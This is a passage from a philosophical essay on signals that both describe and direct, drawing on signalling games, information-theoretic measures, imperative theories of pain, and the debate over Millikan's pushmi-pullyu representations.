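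Suppose the fishing crew now works from two boats with a net stretched between them. When the shoal swims east, the east boat must hold still while the west boat rows. When the shoal swims west, the boats swap jobs. Everyone earns 1 if both boats do the right thing, and 0 otherwise. The lookout can show each boat a different flag.

Chen's summary of the payoffs gives the same pair of acts as correct in both states, which must be a slip. If it were right, the boats could do the same thing every time and would not need the lookout's signal. The equilibria Chen then describes work only if the boats swap jobs between states.

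These equilibria are of two kinds, which Zollman called assertive and directive:

- In an assertive code, the lookout shows both boats the same flag, say red for a shoal swimming east and blue for one swimming west. On red the east boat holds and the west boat rows, and on blue they do the opposite. Red settles where the shoal is going, but it doesn't settle what a boat that sees it will do.
- In a directive code, red gets either boat to hold and blue gets either boat to row. When the shoal swims east, the lookout shows red to the east boat and blue to the west boat. Red settles what a boat will do, but it doesn't settle where the shoal is going, because one of the boats sees red either way.

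Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish using signals to fit acts to the state of the world from using them to fit one agent's acts to another's. Zollman's game involves both, which makes an undivided signal harder to share. A single boat could treat red as "the shoal is swimming east, so hold", but two boats with different jobs can't both use red that way. To share a code, they have to give up red's fixed link to either the state or the act.

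Taken separately, however, each boat is still in the same position as the crew in Lewis's game. In both of the codes above, whenever the east boat sees red, the shoal is swimming east and the boat holds. We can tell the codes apart only by looking at both boats together. Swapping the colours for the west boat alone turns an assertive code into a directive one. There are two perfect codes of each kind, and all four have the same payoff, which gives no reason to expect statements more than commands. Someone applying Millikan's theory to one boat at a time would still find that its flags both describe and direct.

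Some restrictions would favour one kind of code. If the lookout can show only one flag at a time and both boats see it, a directive code is impossible, because it requires showing the boats different flags at once. Broadcasting to receivers with different jobs therefore favours statements. If the boats can't tell which of them is which, they have to respond to a given flag in the same way, and an assertive code is impossible, so addressing interchangeable receivers one at a time favours commands. Animal alarm calls are usually broadcast, but the animals that hear them often need to do much the same thing, in which case an undivided signal still works.

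Chen notes that no perfect code in Zollman's game contains both statements and commands. The game therefore has the same weakness Kerr and Scharp found in Lewis's test.

### What linguists count as a command

Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, agrees that the meanings that evolve in Lewis's games seem to be hybrids of assertions and directives, but thinks earlier models separated the two in the wrong way. Franke argues that models should use the criteria linguists use to tell clause types apart across languages. Linguists studying an unfamiliar language don't identify its imperatives by checking whether people deliberated before they spoke or acted.

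This objection is weaker for animal signals, which Huttegger had in mind as well as human language. Chen accepts that Franke's point doesn't straightforwardly apply to animal signals.

Franke offers two simple models. One separates assertions from imperatives by what they denote, and the other by what they do when used. For the second, Franke argues that the usual modelling techniques aren't enough, because giving an order changes the situation. For example, once a captain has ordered a sailor to lower the sail, the sailor is supposed to lower it, and the rest of the crew can hold the sailor to that. Lewis's game can't represent such obligations. A fishing crew that rows the wrong way gets no payoff, but it hasn't disobeyed anyone. Franke therefore lets norms evolve alongside the meanings of signals.

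Huttegger also connects imperatives with norms, drawing on Harms. Suppose the members of a group usually behave the same way in a given situation, and one of them doesn't. Others might respond with a signal that comes to mean something like "in this situation, do that". The signal is partly factual, because it is appropriate only when somebody has broken the convention, but its main function is to change behaviour. It can do this even if neither party has beliefs or desires, because the model requires only some way of processing information.

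A model with norms is closer to human orders but further from the animals that best fit Millikan's description. A nestling that stays put when its parents give the snake alarm breaks no rule, though it may get eaten. We should therefore be cautious about expecting one model to explain both human imperatives and the directive side of animal signals.

### When the receiver knows something the sender doesn't

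The English sentences "The door is closed" and "Close the door" are both about a door being closed, and their grammar marks which is the statement and which is the command. Chen points out that the signals in Huttegger's and Zollman's games have no parts, so no part of them could mark this difference. In Chen's game, each signal has two parts. The receiver also has some information that the sender lacks, which matters more for undivided signals.

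The lookout and the single fishing crew can illustrate it. The lookout now has two flagpoles, with a white or a black flag on one and a red or a blue flag on the other. The lookout can see whether the shoal is near the shore or far out, and whether it is in the east or the west. Only the crew can feel whether the tide has turned. A shoal near the shore stays where it is, so the crew should row to the side where the lookout saw it. A shoal far out also stays where it is until the tide turns, but then it crosses the bay, and the crew should row to the other side. All eight combinations of distance, side and tide are equally likely, and the right act earns both players 1. One perfect code looks like this:

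| The lookout sees | The lookout raises | The crew rows |
|---|---|---|
| Near, east | White and red | East |
| Near, west | White and blue | West |
| Far, east | Black and red | East, or west if the tide has turned |
| Far, west | Black and blue | West, or east if the tide has turned |

Chen would treat the white flag as an imperative marker, because a crew that sees it can act at once. The black flag would be an indicative marker, because the crew has to consider the tide before it knows what to do. The red flag means "east" in both cases, just as both English sentences are about a door being closed.

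The lookout can see four things and has four pairs of flags, so there are 24 ways to give each sight its own pair. All 24 codes are strict equilibria with a payoff of 1 every time. Eight of them have clean marking, with one flagpole always showing near or far and the other always showing east or west. In the other sixteen, some flags have no constant meaning. For example, red might mean "east" when the shoal is near and "west" when it is far out.

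Chen simulated the game with simple reinforcement learning. Among the runs that ended in one of these 24 codes, about a third ended in one of the eight with clean marking, as we would expect if the players had picked one of the 24 at random. So players can learn to mark the difference, but they have no reason to prefer marking it, because a crew that memorises four unrelated pairs of flags does just as well. Clean marking might help if the crew sometimes had to work out the meaning of a new pair of flags from its parts, but this never happens in Chen's game.

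Another, simpler reading of the flags is that white means "near" and black means "far", which would make every signal a statement. Chen accepts this reading as legitimate, but suggests it would be less attractive if the receiver had to decide whether to check the extra information before acting. Chen leaves that step out to keep the game simple.

Even on Chen's reading, the imperatives aren't pure commands. White and red together show the crew everything the lookout can see, and also determine that the crew will row east. The imperatives therefore work like the undivided signals in Lewis's game. The signals with a black flag are the new kind, because they show the crew where the fish were without determining where it will row.

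Taking the tide into account raises the crew's average payoff from ¾ to 1. If the crew ignored the tide, each pair of flags would always send it the same way, and it would find all of the near shoals but only half of the far ones. Undivided signals earn less because the right act depends on something the lookout doesn't know, so the lookout can't safely command any single act.

A defender of Millikan could reply that black and red together make a conditional command, "row east, unless the tide has turned". This fits the game, since the crew uses the flags only to decide where to row. The reply would be less convincing if the crew also used what it learned about the fish for other purposes, such as choosing which net to bring.

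Chen also assumes that the receiver can combine a signal with something it has noticed itself. This is close to the practical inference that Millikan thinks the simplest users of signals can't make. A receiver that couldn't combine the two would earn at most ¾, even if the sender signalled exactly where the fish were.

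## How can the balance between fact and command be measured?

Zollman's test requires a signal to settle the state or the act completely, and few real signals do. A lookout in fog may raise the wrong flag, and a tired crew may row the wrong way even when the flag is right. Information theory can handle these cases because it measures how much a signal changes the odds. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) takes this measure twice for every signal, once for the state the sender has seen and once for the act the receiver will take.

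In Lewis's fishing game, the chance that the shoal is in the east is ½ before the lookout raises a flag, and 1 once the red flag is up. The chance has doubled, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the red flag carries one bit of information about the state. A flag that left the chance at ½ would carry zero bits. Mutual information is the average of these logarithms over every combination of flag and state, with more weight on the combinations that occur more often. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

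I(M; W) = Σ p(m, w) × log₂ [p(w | m) / p(w)]

Here m is a signal, w is a state, p(m, w) is the probability that they occur together, and p(w | m) is the probability of the state given the signal. Replacing the states with acts gives I(M; A), the information that signals carry about what the receiver will do. In Lewis's game, both figures are one bit when the players have a perfect code.

Suppose fog makes the lookout raise the wrong flag one time in ten, while the crew still always rows east on red and west on blue. The flags now carry about 0.53 bits about the state and one bit about the act. By this measure they have become more like commands, although only the lookout's accuracy has changed. If the crew made the mistakes instead, the flags would count as more like statements. So a gap between the two figures doesn't always mean that a signal has a different function.

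### One code, two boats

In Zollman's game, the gap comes from the code itself. Chen describes the calculation as averaging over the two boats, so we can think of this as picking a boat at random and looking only at the flag it sees.

In the assertive code, red carries one bit of information about the state and zero bits about the act, because each act still has a probability of ½. These amounts are reversed in the directive code, where each state still has a probability of ½.

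| Code | Bits about the state | Bits about the act | State, if we know which boat | Act, if we know which boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assertive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Directive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The difference disappears once we know which boat saw the flag. Even when we average over the boats, the result depends on what we count as an act. If we count what the two boats do together as one act, red in the assertive code determines that act, so the flag carries one bit about it after all.

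Chen's game with the tide has a similar feature. Each pair of flags carries two bits about where the lookout saw the fish, since it picks out one of four equally likely places. The white and red pair also carries one bit about the act. The black and red pair carries zero bits about the act, because the crew is equally likely to row either way, but it carries one bit if we know whether the tide has turned.

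Averaging makes more sense in Chen's game, because the same crew must consider the tide each time it sees a black flag, whereas a boat in Zollman's game has a fixed job and never needs to consider which boat it is. A signal that carries little information about the act is good evidence of a separate fact only if the receiver itself combines the signal with whatever else varies.

### Is pain a command?

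In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, Martínez and Klein (2016) apply signalling games to communication inside one organism, where one part of the body detects trouble and another controls what the animal does. They argue that the pain signal between the two parts has mostly imperative content.

Their argument depends on how varied the states and acts are. A signal is imperative to the extent that many different states produce it while the same kind of act is best in all of them. It is indicative to the extent that it picks out one kind of state, and the best response varies with the circumstances. People feel pain from fresh injuries, from heat that is about to injure them, from hard exercise, and for weeks while a sprain heals. Klein thinks it helps to protect the body part in each case. His example is a weightlifter whose lower back starts to hurt partway through an exercise.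 The lifter may not know whether the back is injured, tired or about to be injured, but knows to stop.

We can express this in bits with an invented example. Suppose an animal's ankle can be in eight equally likely conditions. Four are threats, such as a fresh sprain or a healing one, and the ankle hurts in all four and no others. Protecting the ankle scores 1 under a threat and 0 otherwise, while carrying on as usual scores 0 under a threat and 1 otherwise. The animal always responds correctly.

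- Pain raises the chance of each threatening condition from ⅛ to ¼, which is one bit.
- It raises the chance of protecting the ankle from ½ to 1, which is also one bit.

Pain carries one bit about the ankle's condition and one bit about the act, so comparing bits makes it perfectly balanced. The case for reading pain as a command depends on how much uncertainty is left. Identifying one of eight conditions takes three bits, so pain leaves two bits of uncertainty about the ankle but none about the act.

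Even this comparison depends on how finely we divide the states and acts. Indicative theories of pain, as Coninx describes them, hold that pain represents the body as damaged, disturbed or disordered. If "something is threatening the ankle" counts as a single state, pain fully specifies the state as well as the act. If limping, resting and pulling away count as different acts, pain no longer fully specifies the act. We can't choose between these divisions by arithmetic, so to support their conclusion, Martínez and Klein need another reason to treat the various threats as different states and the various kinds of protection as the same act.

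Klein has another argument, which doesn't depend on counting. People with serious injuries sometimes feel no pain in an emergency. A report of damage would be just as true then as later, but an order to rest could be disastrous for someone who needs to get away and find help.

### Objections to the imperative theory

Many defenders of the imperative view want it to explain how pain feels as well as what it represents. In *Pain as Reasons*, Martínez defines imperativism as the view that the pleasant or unpleasant quality of certain experiences depends on their imperative content. Part of its appeal is that indicative theories have trouble explaining this quality. As Bain puts the challenge, it is unclear how representing an objective state of the body would explain why pain is unpleasant and why it moves us to act. A command would at least explain why pain moves us to act.

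Coninx replies in *Pain experiences and their link to action* (2020) that no command meets imperative theories' own standards. The command would have to be present in every pain, and having it would have to be enough to make an experience a pain. Coninx argues that adding some non-imperative content doesn't solve this either. Klein's candidate, roughly "protect this body part", is broad enough to cover both snatching a hand from a flame and limping on a bad ankle. But its breadth makes the second requirement harder to meet, since someone might feel the need to protect a loose tooth that doesn't hurt. This is a serious problem for a theory of how pain feels, but less so for the signalling model, which can be right about pain's function even if commands don't explain its unpleasantness.

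Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward also object that pain motivates people to get rid of the pain itself. Someone with a headache takes a painkiller without supposing that it will repair anything, and the command "protect your head" doesn't seem to explain this. Martínez (2021), in *Imperative Transparency*, accepts that a command about the body can't give pain this self-directed force, but denies that pain has it. On this view, pain is about dealing with threats to the body, so taking the painkiller needs another explanation, perhaps an ordinary desire to stop an unpleasant experience. This reply is reasonable for adults, who have many desires about their own experiences, but it means that much of what people do about pain doesn't come from pain's own command.

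Pain may also have more than one function. De Luca-Noronha and de Souza Campos (2025), in *Expanding Evaluativism*, point out that it signals actual damage and may also prevent potential harm, and they note that some philosophers deny that pain is a single kind of thing. Martínez and Klein can treat some of this variety as support for their account, since they expect pain to have many causes. But if different pains call for really different responses, one model with one signal may be the wrong place to start.

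### Why correlation isn't enough

Mutual information does not measure whether a signal helps anyone. Suppose the fishing crew gets its code backwards and always rows west on a red flag, which is raised when the fish are in the east. The flags still carry one bit about the state and one bit about the act, but nobody ever catches a fish. Skyrms points out that both figures can be as high here as in a perfect signalling system.

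Skyrms's account also makes error hard to explain. It defines a signal's informational content as a list of the changes the signal makes to the probability of each state. If there are four equally likely states and a signal leaves only the second possible, the list is −∞, 2, −∞, −∞, because the second state has gained two bits and the others have dropped to zero probability. A signal that sometimes occurs in the wrong state has a different list, which already allows for those occasions. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch argues that the account therefore can't accommodate misrepresentation.

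Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, keep informational content, which they write more simply as the probability of each state given the signal. They add a second measure, functional content, which weighs each state by how much it helps to explain why sender and receiver keep using the signal as they do. It applies only if selection or learning is holding their behaviour at an equilibrium, and if the receiver responds differently to at least one other signal. The calculation has three steps:

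1. Find the baseline, which is what each player would earn on average if the receiver ignored all signals and always did whatever single act was best for it.
2. For each state in which the sender uses the signal, find how far above the baseline the receiver's response takes each player. Use the smaller of the two gains, or zero if either player fails to beat the baseline.
3. Multiply each gain by the probability of that state given the signal, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

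In one of their examples, there are three equally likely states but only two signals, so the sender uses the same signal for states 1 and 2. The receiver responds with an act that earns each player 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, against a baseline of 4. The signal's informational content is evenly split between the two states, but its functional content is state 1 alone, because in state 2 the players do no better than they would without signals. If the act earned 5 in state 2, the baseline would still be 4, so the gains would be 3 and 1. The functional content would then be three-quarters state 1 and one-quarter state 2.

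Functional content allows a signal to be false. In another of their examples, male animals can send a costly signal of high quality. High-quality males always send it, and low-quality males sometimes do. A female who sees the signal accepts the male half the time, and there is a 50% chance that he is of high quality. The signal rules out neither quality, so its informational content isn't a definite claim. But both sexes do better than their baseline only when the male is of high quality, so the functional content is "high quality", and the signal is false when a low-quality male sends it. Millikan's theory treats a beaver's false alarm in the same way.

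Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has gaps. In some games with costly signals, both players end up worse off than they would be without signalling, so their signals have no functional content, even though they match the states perfectly. In other games, a signal covers two states, and the sender benefits in one while the receiver benefits in the other. Merging the two states might help, but Shea and colleagues have no settled rule for when to do that.

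Functional content covers only states of the world, which is a bigger gap when comparing facts with commands. A matching measure for acts would identify which responses to a signal take both players above the baseline. In Lewis's game, red would then put all its weight on one state, the eastern shoal, and all its weight on one act, rowing east, so it would still be undivided. In the ankle example, pain would spread its weight evenly over four conditions but put all of it on protecting the ankle. This agrees with Martínez and Klein's reading, although it still depends on counting the four conditions separately.

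### Measuring activations

Researchers could record a neural network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input, alongside its inputs and outputs. They could then estimate how much information an activation carries about the network's surroundings and about what the network will do next. High estimates for both would show that an observer could use the activation to predict both, but not that the network uses it for either.

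Calcott and colleagues illustrate the problem using a simple organism in which a signal travels from a sensor to a muscle, while an exact copy travels down a channel that leads nowhere. If the signal carries one bit of information about the act, so does the copy. To distinguish the two, they propose holding the world fixed, changing one signal at a time and measuring how much the act changes. When each signal has two equally likely values, this measure gives one bit for the working channel and zero for the copy.

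They also describe an organism with two working channels, only one of which is active at a time. Each channel carries one bit about the act, even if one is active just 1% of the time, but their measure of control gives nearly all the credit to the channel that is usually active.

This kind of test could show that an activation in a network affects behaviour, but not that it has directive content. Changing an activation might produce an output that training never favoured, and a state that merely triggers behaviour would also pass the test.

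Varying the network's task would be more informative. Suppose a network learns to move towards a red object in one task and away from it in another, and the object is equally often on the left and on the right. An activation that tracks the object's side could carry one bit about where the object is but, across both tasks combined, zero bits about which way the network moves. Within either task, it would carry one bit about each. The arithmetic is the same as for Zollman's two boats, but here a single network has to combine the object's position with the task, as Chen's crew combines the flags with the tide. If changing the activation changed the movement in opposite directions in the two tasks, the network would be using the same fact to produce two different responses.

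Measuring functional content would also require an experiment on training. To find the baseline, researchers could replace the activation with a constant, retrain the rest of the network to perform as well as possible, and see in which situations the reward falls. This would give some evidence of what the activation is for, provided that training had converged and the retrained network hadn't learned to get the same information another way. Researchers would still have to choose which situations and outputs to count as different, and finer or coarser distinctions could change whether the activation looked more like a fact or a command.

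## Does the theory make every representation descriptive and directive?

Measuring the balance between descriptive and directive content is only worthwhile if states can differ in that balance. Millikan thinks that many human beliefs only describe and many desires only direct, but Artiga argues that Millikan's own theory doesn't allow this. If Artiga is right, every possible representation meets the conditions that make a hen's call both descriptive and directive, so even a belief about the weather has directive content.

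### The argument step by step

In Artiga's statement of the theory, a producer has the function of helping a consumer by producing a state when a certain condition holds. The consumer has the function of bringing about an effect, or a range of effects, and the explanation of its past success has to include that condition. Only the least detailed explanation counts. A complete explanation of how hearts have pumped blood would include the fact that gravity stayed constant, so if complete explanations counted, almost every representation would be partly about gravity. The least detailed explanation needs to include only oxygen, connected blood vessels and regular electrical impulses.

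One of Artiga's examples is the red-backed salamander, which forages less when the water around it smells of predators such as garter snakes. Some state inside the salamander links the smell to the change in behaviour. Foraging less helped only when a predator was near, and at other times the animal missed food or a chance to mate, so the state describes a predator as nearby. The state also has the function of making the salamander forage less, which gives it directive content on Millikan's account.

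Artiga thinks we can repeat this reasoning for any representation at all:

1. A state is a representation if and only if it stands between a producer and a consumer that are related in this way.
2. For any such state, some condition explains the consumer's success, and there are some effects that the state is supposed to make the consumer produce.
3. The state describes that condition, because this is how the theory defines descriptive content.
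4. The state directs the consumer to produce those effects, because this is how the theory defines directive content.
5. Therefore, every representation necessarily has both kinds of content.

The word "necessarily" makes the conclusion much stronger. Artiga grants that some people could accept a discovery that every representation on Earth happens to do both jobs. But Millikan's theory is meant to explain what representations are, much as chemistry explains what water is, so if the argument works, nothing could have a purely factual belief.

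The conclusion would also remove what Artiga considers the main reason for believing in undivided states. On a simpler theory, a beaver's splash only means "danger" and has no directive content. Millikan's theory seems to have an advantage over this one because it can explain where orders and desires come from. If the simplest states already contained a directive element, evolution only had to separate it from the descriptive one. But if no state can have one element without the other, evolution could not have separated them. Artiga leaves open whether we should give up undivided states or revise Millikan's theory.

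Another of Millikan's reasons is that simple animals can't combine facts with goals. But on the simpler theory, a beaver doesn't need to represent a goal if its nervous system just makes it dive whenever it hears the splash.

### Can the theory limit directive content to some states?

A defender of Millikan could say that a representation only has to help its consumer, without being supposed to make it do anything. Artiga replies that, in this theory, helping a consumer just means helping it perform its functions. We also need to consider some of a state's effects to work out what it describes. For example, we couldn't say that the splash means danger without considering what diving is good for.

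A more promising defence is to attribute directive content only to coupled states, whose function is to produce a particular response. The philosopher David Papineau took this view in *The Roots of Reason* (2003). On his account, a state becomes purely informational when it is no longer devoted to any specific behaviour. Millikan wrote something similar in 2004 about representations of properties that an animal can use for purposes not settled in advance.

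Artiga objects that this defence could explain pure descriptions but not pure commands, because coupled states would still have both kinds of content and decoupled states would only describe.

Artiga also denies that the defence yields pure descriptions. Suppose some beavers respond to a splash by hiding or running away, while others go towards it to attack the predator or go to protect the burrow. A few stop and think about what to do. Suppose too that all these responses have helped to keep the signal in use. The splash isn't tied to any one response, but it still means danger, because each response was useful only when a predator was around.

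To reach that answer, we had to decide which responses to include. A beaver might once have dropped a branch in surprise, but that response doesn't help explain why beavers still splash. Artiga concludes that the splash is supposed to cause a definite set of responses and so has directive content, though perhaps of a vaguer kind. Millikan's own treatment of perception gives this some support. In 1995 she counted seeing the layout of one's surroundings as partly directive, even though it allows many different movements.

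Another defence would limit directive content to "basic" representations. Artiga asks for an objective property that separates basic states from the rest and explains why their content differs. Simple states tend to be about concrete things, but that has no bearing on whether they direct action. The property would also have to separate some human representations from others, because Millikan counts "we don't eat peas with our fingers" as both descriptive and directive. A sharp boundary is harder to defend because she also thinks representations form a continuum, in which the simplest chemical signals in the body count as representations in the way that zero counts as a number.

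### Has Artiga described Millikan's theory correctly?

Millikan replied in a comment in *Erkenntnis*, listed under 2023 in her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). She had noticed that other philosophers were treating the argument as definitive. In her view, it rests on misunderstandings of her position and omits central features of her theory that are incompatible with the argument's conclusion.

This complaint looks fair when we compare the argument with other statements of Millikan's theory. In *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a producer of descriptions has the function of making signs that match some state of affairs, so that the consumer can do its job. A producer of directives has the function of making signs that guide the consumer's action, and the consumer's function is to make the world match them. Artiga's definition, however, requires every producer to make its sign when some condition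 already holds. Producers of descriptions do that, so the definition rules out pure commands from the start. Artiga even remarks that the core theory is most naturally read as covering only descriptions.

The premise about directive content is also looser than Millikan's definition. She requires a directive to guide its users so that they produce its satisfaction condition, whereas Artiga requires only that the state is supposed to make the consumer produce some effect. Millikan's umbrella example shows the difference. The belief that the umbrella is in the closet leads its owner to the closet if she wants to stay dry. If she is wondering whether Susan has returned the umbrella, it leads her to conclude that Susan has. The belief helps to guide her in both cases, but her goal depends on what she wants. If she wanted to stay dry and learned that the umbrella was in the car, she would look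 there instead, but her goal would be the same. By contrast, when a hen calls from a new place, the chicks are supposed to end up somewhere new.

So Millikan can deny that the belief is a directive, even though it has many useful effects. It is harder for her to find directives that don't also describe. Thirst, for example, has the function of getting an animal to drink. Drinking has helped animals when they were short of water, and that is usually when they get thirsty. Thirst therefore seems both to direct the animal to drink and to describe its body as short of water.

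According to *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018), Millikan's test for a purely directive representation is whether the system can detect that the goal has been reached and then stops pursuing it. Thirst could pass this test and still indicate that the body needs water, which would make it descriptive too. A better reason to think some desires are purely directive is that they can arise in many different situations. A person might want to see Rome because of a film, a friend's photographs or a cheap flight, so the desire doesn't indicate any one of these.

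### Shea's criterion

Shea avoids the problem with producers and consumers by defining content without them. The starting point is a system's "task functions". These are outcomes that the system produces robustly, in a range of conditions, and that have become stable through evolution, learning or their contribution to the organism's survival. Suppose that a state inside the system correlates with some condition C, and that this correlation directly helps to explain how the system performs its task functions, rather than helping only because the state also correlates with something else. Shea then distinguishes the two kinds of content as follows:

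- The state has the directive content "produce C" if its producing C is part of that direct explanation.
- The state has the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's obtaining when the state occurs is part of a direct explanation that does not go via the state's producing C.

The last condition is needed because successful commands also correlate with facts. When a state with the content "get sugar" occurs, the animal is more likely to get sugar, but only because the state causes it to. That shouldn't make the state a description. A state can have both kinds of content if it has two roles. For example, a command to raise an arm also describes the arm as about to go up if the muscles that keep the body balanced use the command as a sign that it will.

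Shea applies the criterion to a choice task that Mante and colleagues studied in 2013. Monkeys watched moving coloured dots and had to choose left or right. In some trials the reward depended on the dots' main colour, and in others on their main direction of motion. One state in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked which rule applied. Another tracked both the colour and the motion. The brain then used whichever of the two mattered in that trial to form a third state, which drove the choice.

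On this criterion, the states for the rule and the dots are both descriptive. They help the monkey because they match the current rule and dots, and the right choice for the same dots depends on the rule. The state that drives the choice is directive. It also correlates with a complicated fact, such as the dots being mostly red or mostly moving left, but this correlation adds nothing to the explanation of how the monkey succeeds, because the other states track colour, motion and the rule more closely. So none of the three states is both descriptive and directive.

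The honey bee's dance, by contrast, became established because it correlates both with where the nectar is and with where the recruits fly, so Shea agrees with Millikan that it describes and directs. The criterion therefore allows for pushmi-pullyu representations without making every representation one, which is what Millikan wanted.

Shea also replies to Artiga that if a state can lead to many responses, its supposed directive content would be a long disjunction, "do this or that or that". Such disjunctions rarely explain why a particular response occurred or became established, and no plausible account of how a system works out what to do would include a step that represented one. They would also give many different states the same directive content. Shea thinks Millikan could reply in a similar way, because on her theory directive content comes from the most immediate explanation of the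 behaviour.

Chen's game with the tide supports this reply. If the black and red flags directed the crew to "row east or west", the crew would obey by rowing either way. Black and blue flags would give the same order, even though they show that the fish are somewhere else.

Artiga could avoid this objection by reading the flags as the conditional command "row east, unless the tide has turned", but a conditional command works much less well for the umbrella belief. Its directive would need one condition for staying dry, another for answering a question about Susan, and more for uses that nobody has thought of yet. These instructions are connected only because they all make sense if there is an umbrella in the closet. The belief's descriptive content already explains all of them, so listing them as directive content adds nothing.

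Shea's criterion also allows a state to be a command without being a description. An animal can't get sugar unless there is some, but "get sugar" doesn't describe sugar as being nearby if the state is just as likely to occur when there isn't any. Thirst, however, is probably both descriptive and directive, because it tends to occur when the body needs water, and the same may be true of other basic bodily drives.

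### When is a directive only a trigger?

Shea lets a state count as a directive even if it always produces the same movement. Ward would call many such states triggers, which are states or structures that reliably cause a specific behaviour without representing it. In an example from the philosopher Carolyn Price, the heart's contractions make the blood carry oxygen and nutrients around the body, but it would be odd to say that the heart tells the blood to deliver them.

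The heart also shows a limit of the signalling models. If a signal is more of a command the more tightly it is linked to one response, a heartbeat would seem to be a clear command. Ward's explanation is that these models assume a signal is a representation and only determine its kind.

Ward requires that a directive state be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours, and that its causal contribution be specific, meaning that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while she throws a ball, but they don't represent "throw the ball", because they contribute in the same way to many other actions. The first requirement is only that the state be "decouplable" from any particular behaviour, so it need not have produced more than one in the past. A brain state that has always produced the same grasping movement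 still qualifies if it would produce a different one after the loss of a finger.

Ward's test blocks Artiga's argument at the premise about directive content, because being supposed to cause an effect is no longer enough to give a state such content. If the salamander's state can only make it forage less, and only in one way, the state is a trigger and has no directive content. It could still mean that a predator is nearby, since the test doesn't rule out descriptive content. The simpler theory that Artiga describes may therefore be right for states like this one.

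The hen's call, by contrast, passes the test and has directive content, if Millikan is right about how it works. The call is supposed to get the chicks to reach the food and eat, and this outcome changes with the call, because a call from a different place should bring them to a different place. Ward counts grasps from different starting positions of the hand as different behaviours, and says the same of bees adjusting their flight to the wind. By that standard, the chicks' different paths to the food are different behaviours too.

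This result depends on how finely we divide behaviours, which Ward recognises as a difficulty. If a heart beating 80 times a minute counts as behaving differently from one beating 90 times, even a heartbeat might be a command. Ward suggests that one way to address this is to count two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the state treats them as different. This would support counting the call as a command, because a chick has to turn one way in some cases and the other way in others.

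A harder test would put a wire fence between the chicks and the hen, with a gap at one end. Chicks that only turn towards the sound and run would get stuck at the wire. If the chicks went to the gap instead, even though this meant moving away from the sound at first, the call could lead them to the food in more than one way. This wouldn't show that they had a separate belief about the food, because they might still be unable to use the call for anything except going to eat.

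Nestling Japanese tits are a weaker case by this test, though they looked like one of the best examples of an undivided state because their responses are so direct. If the crow alarm can only make them crouch, it may be a trigger that also carries a description. An undivided state has to be closely tied to an outcome, but if it is tied too closely to one movement, it has nothing left to direct.

Artiga's imaginary beavers are a poor example of a decoupled state for the same reason. Hiding, running away and attacking the predator are different ways of dealing with a threat, so on Ward's test the splash could well direct beavers to deal with it. The umbrella belief is a better example, because staying dry and finding out about Susan have no outcome in common.

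### Which replies succeed?

Millikan successfully answers the claim that her theory makes every representation both descriptive and directive. Artiga's argument assumes that every representation includes a description and that almost any useful effect counts as a directive, but Millikan is committed to neither assumption. Her theory still needs a clearer account of what makes a command purely directive.

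Shea's reply is the most complete because it allows for pure descriptions, pure commands and undivided states, and gives a reason for each. But it does this by replacing part of Millikan's theory, so it defends undivided states better than it defends her original definitions.

Ward's criterion also stops the argument, but it has a more serious drawback, because neuroscientists would have to stop calling many states representations. Ward accepts this and thinks they use the word too freely anyway. Shea objects to a similar requirement of Price's because it would leave out motor commands, which are important for explaining behaviour. The example of the heart is a good reason to want some requirement of this kind, though Ward's version needs a firmer rule for counting behaviours.

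These replies remove Artiga's reason for thinking that pure commands could not have developed from undivided states, but they don't show that pure commands did develop that way. Millikan's history of beliefs and desires also needs an explanation of what animals gained by separating facts from goals.

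## Does such a state have two contents, one, or no definite content?

Shea's criterion and Ward's test help to decide which states describe and direct at once, but philosophers also disagree about what content these states have. Such a state might have two contents or a single content that no human sentence expresses, or there might be no fact about how its content divides.

Mussels are useful for comparing these views because their behaviour is so simple. They clump together when the water carries chemical traces of a predator, such as a crab. Suppose the mussel's receptors respond to these traces by producing an inner state whose only effect is to make the mussel crawl to its neighbours and fasten itself to them. Suppose too that clumping kept past mussels alive when a predator was near, and otherwise only reduced their feeding time.

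The traces aren't true or false. Mann (2018), in *Consequences of a Functional Account of Information*, calls signs like these natural signs, because their source and user haven't evolved to work together. The crab gains nothing when a mussel detects it. The mussel's inner state is different, because selection has fitted the receptors that produce it to the muscles that respond to it.

### Two contents

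Millikan holds that the state has two contents. She ties every content to a description or a directive, so we have to specify which one we are asking about, just as we have to specify a starting point when we ask how far away a town is. The mussel's state can mean "there's a predator nearby" as a description and "join the others" as a directive.

As with the hen's call, either content can fail without the other. If a researcher pours in water from a tank of crabs, the state is false, but the mussel may still join a clump. If a real crab approaches a mussel alone on a bare rock, the state is true, but the mussel can't join a clump as the state directs.

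Separate failures don't prove that there are two contents. Someone ordered to fetch the red book can fail by fetching a blue book or by fetching nothing, but both are failures to carry out the order. The mussel's failures, however, differ in direction of fit. If there is no crab, the mussel shouldn't have been in that state, whereas if it can't reach a clump, the state was appropriate and the outcome was wrong.

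The two contents can be the same, as Millikan thinks they are in human intentions. If someone intends to leave at noon, her leaving at noon would both fulfil the intention and make it true. Some of Millikan's other cases have more than two conditions. When a chair says "The meeting is adjourned", the sentence is true in one way if the speaker really is the chair and the time is right, and in another way if the proceedings then stop. It also directs people to stop. If the members keep debating, only the first of these conditions holds. The "two" in Millikan's view therefore refers to attitudes, and there can be fewer or more separate conditions.

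OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, also attributes two contents to pushmi-pullyu representations. But a belief joined to a desire would have two contents as well, so anyone who holds this view needs a test for telling a pushmi-pullyu representation from such a pair.

### Can the animal take the fact out?

The philosopher Mark Bauer offers a test based on logical inference. From "A and B" we can infer "A" alone, and if we also know that A leads to C, we can conclude C. Bauer argues that an animal does something equivalent if it can isolate the descriptive half of a state and use it as a separate premise. In that case the state is a conjunction, not a pushmi-pullyu representation. It is also a conjunction if the animal formed it by joining a fact to a goal. An animal could still reason with an undivided state by using it as a whole.

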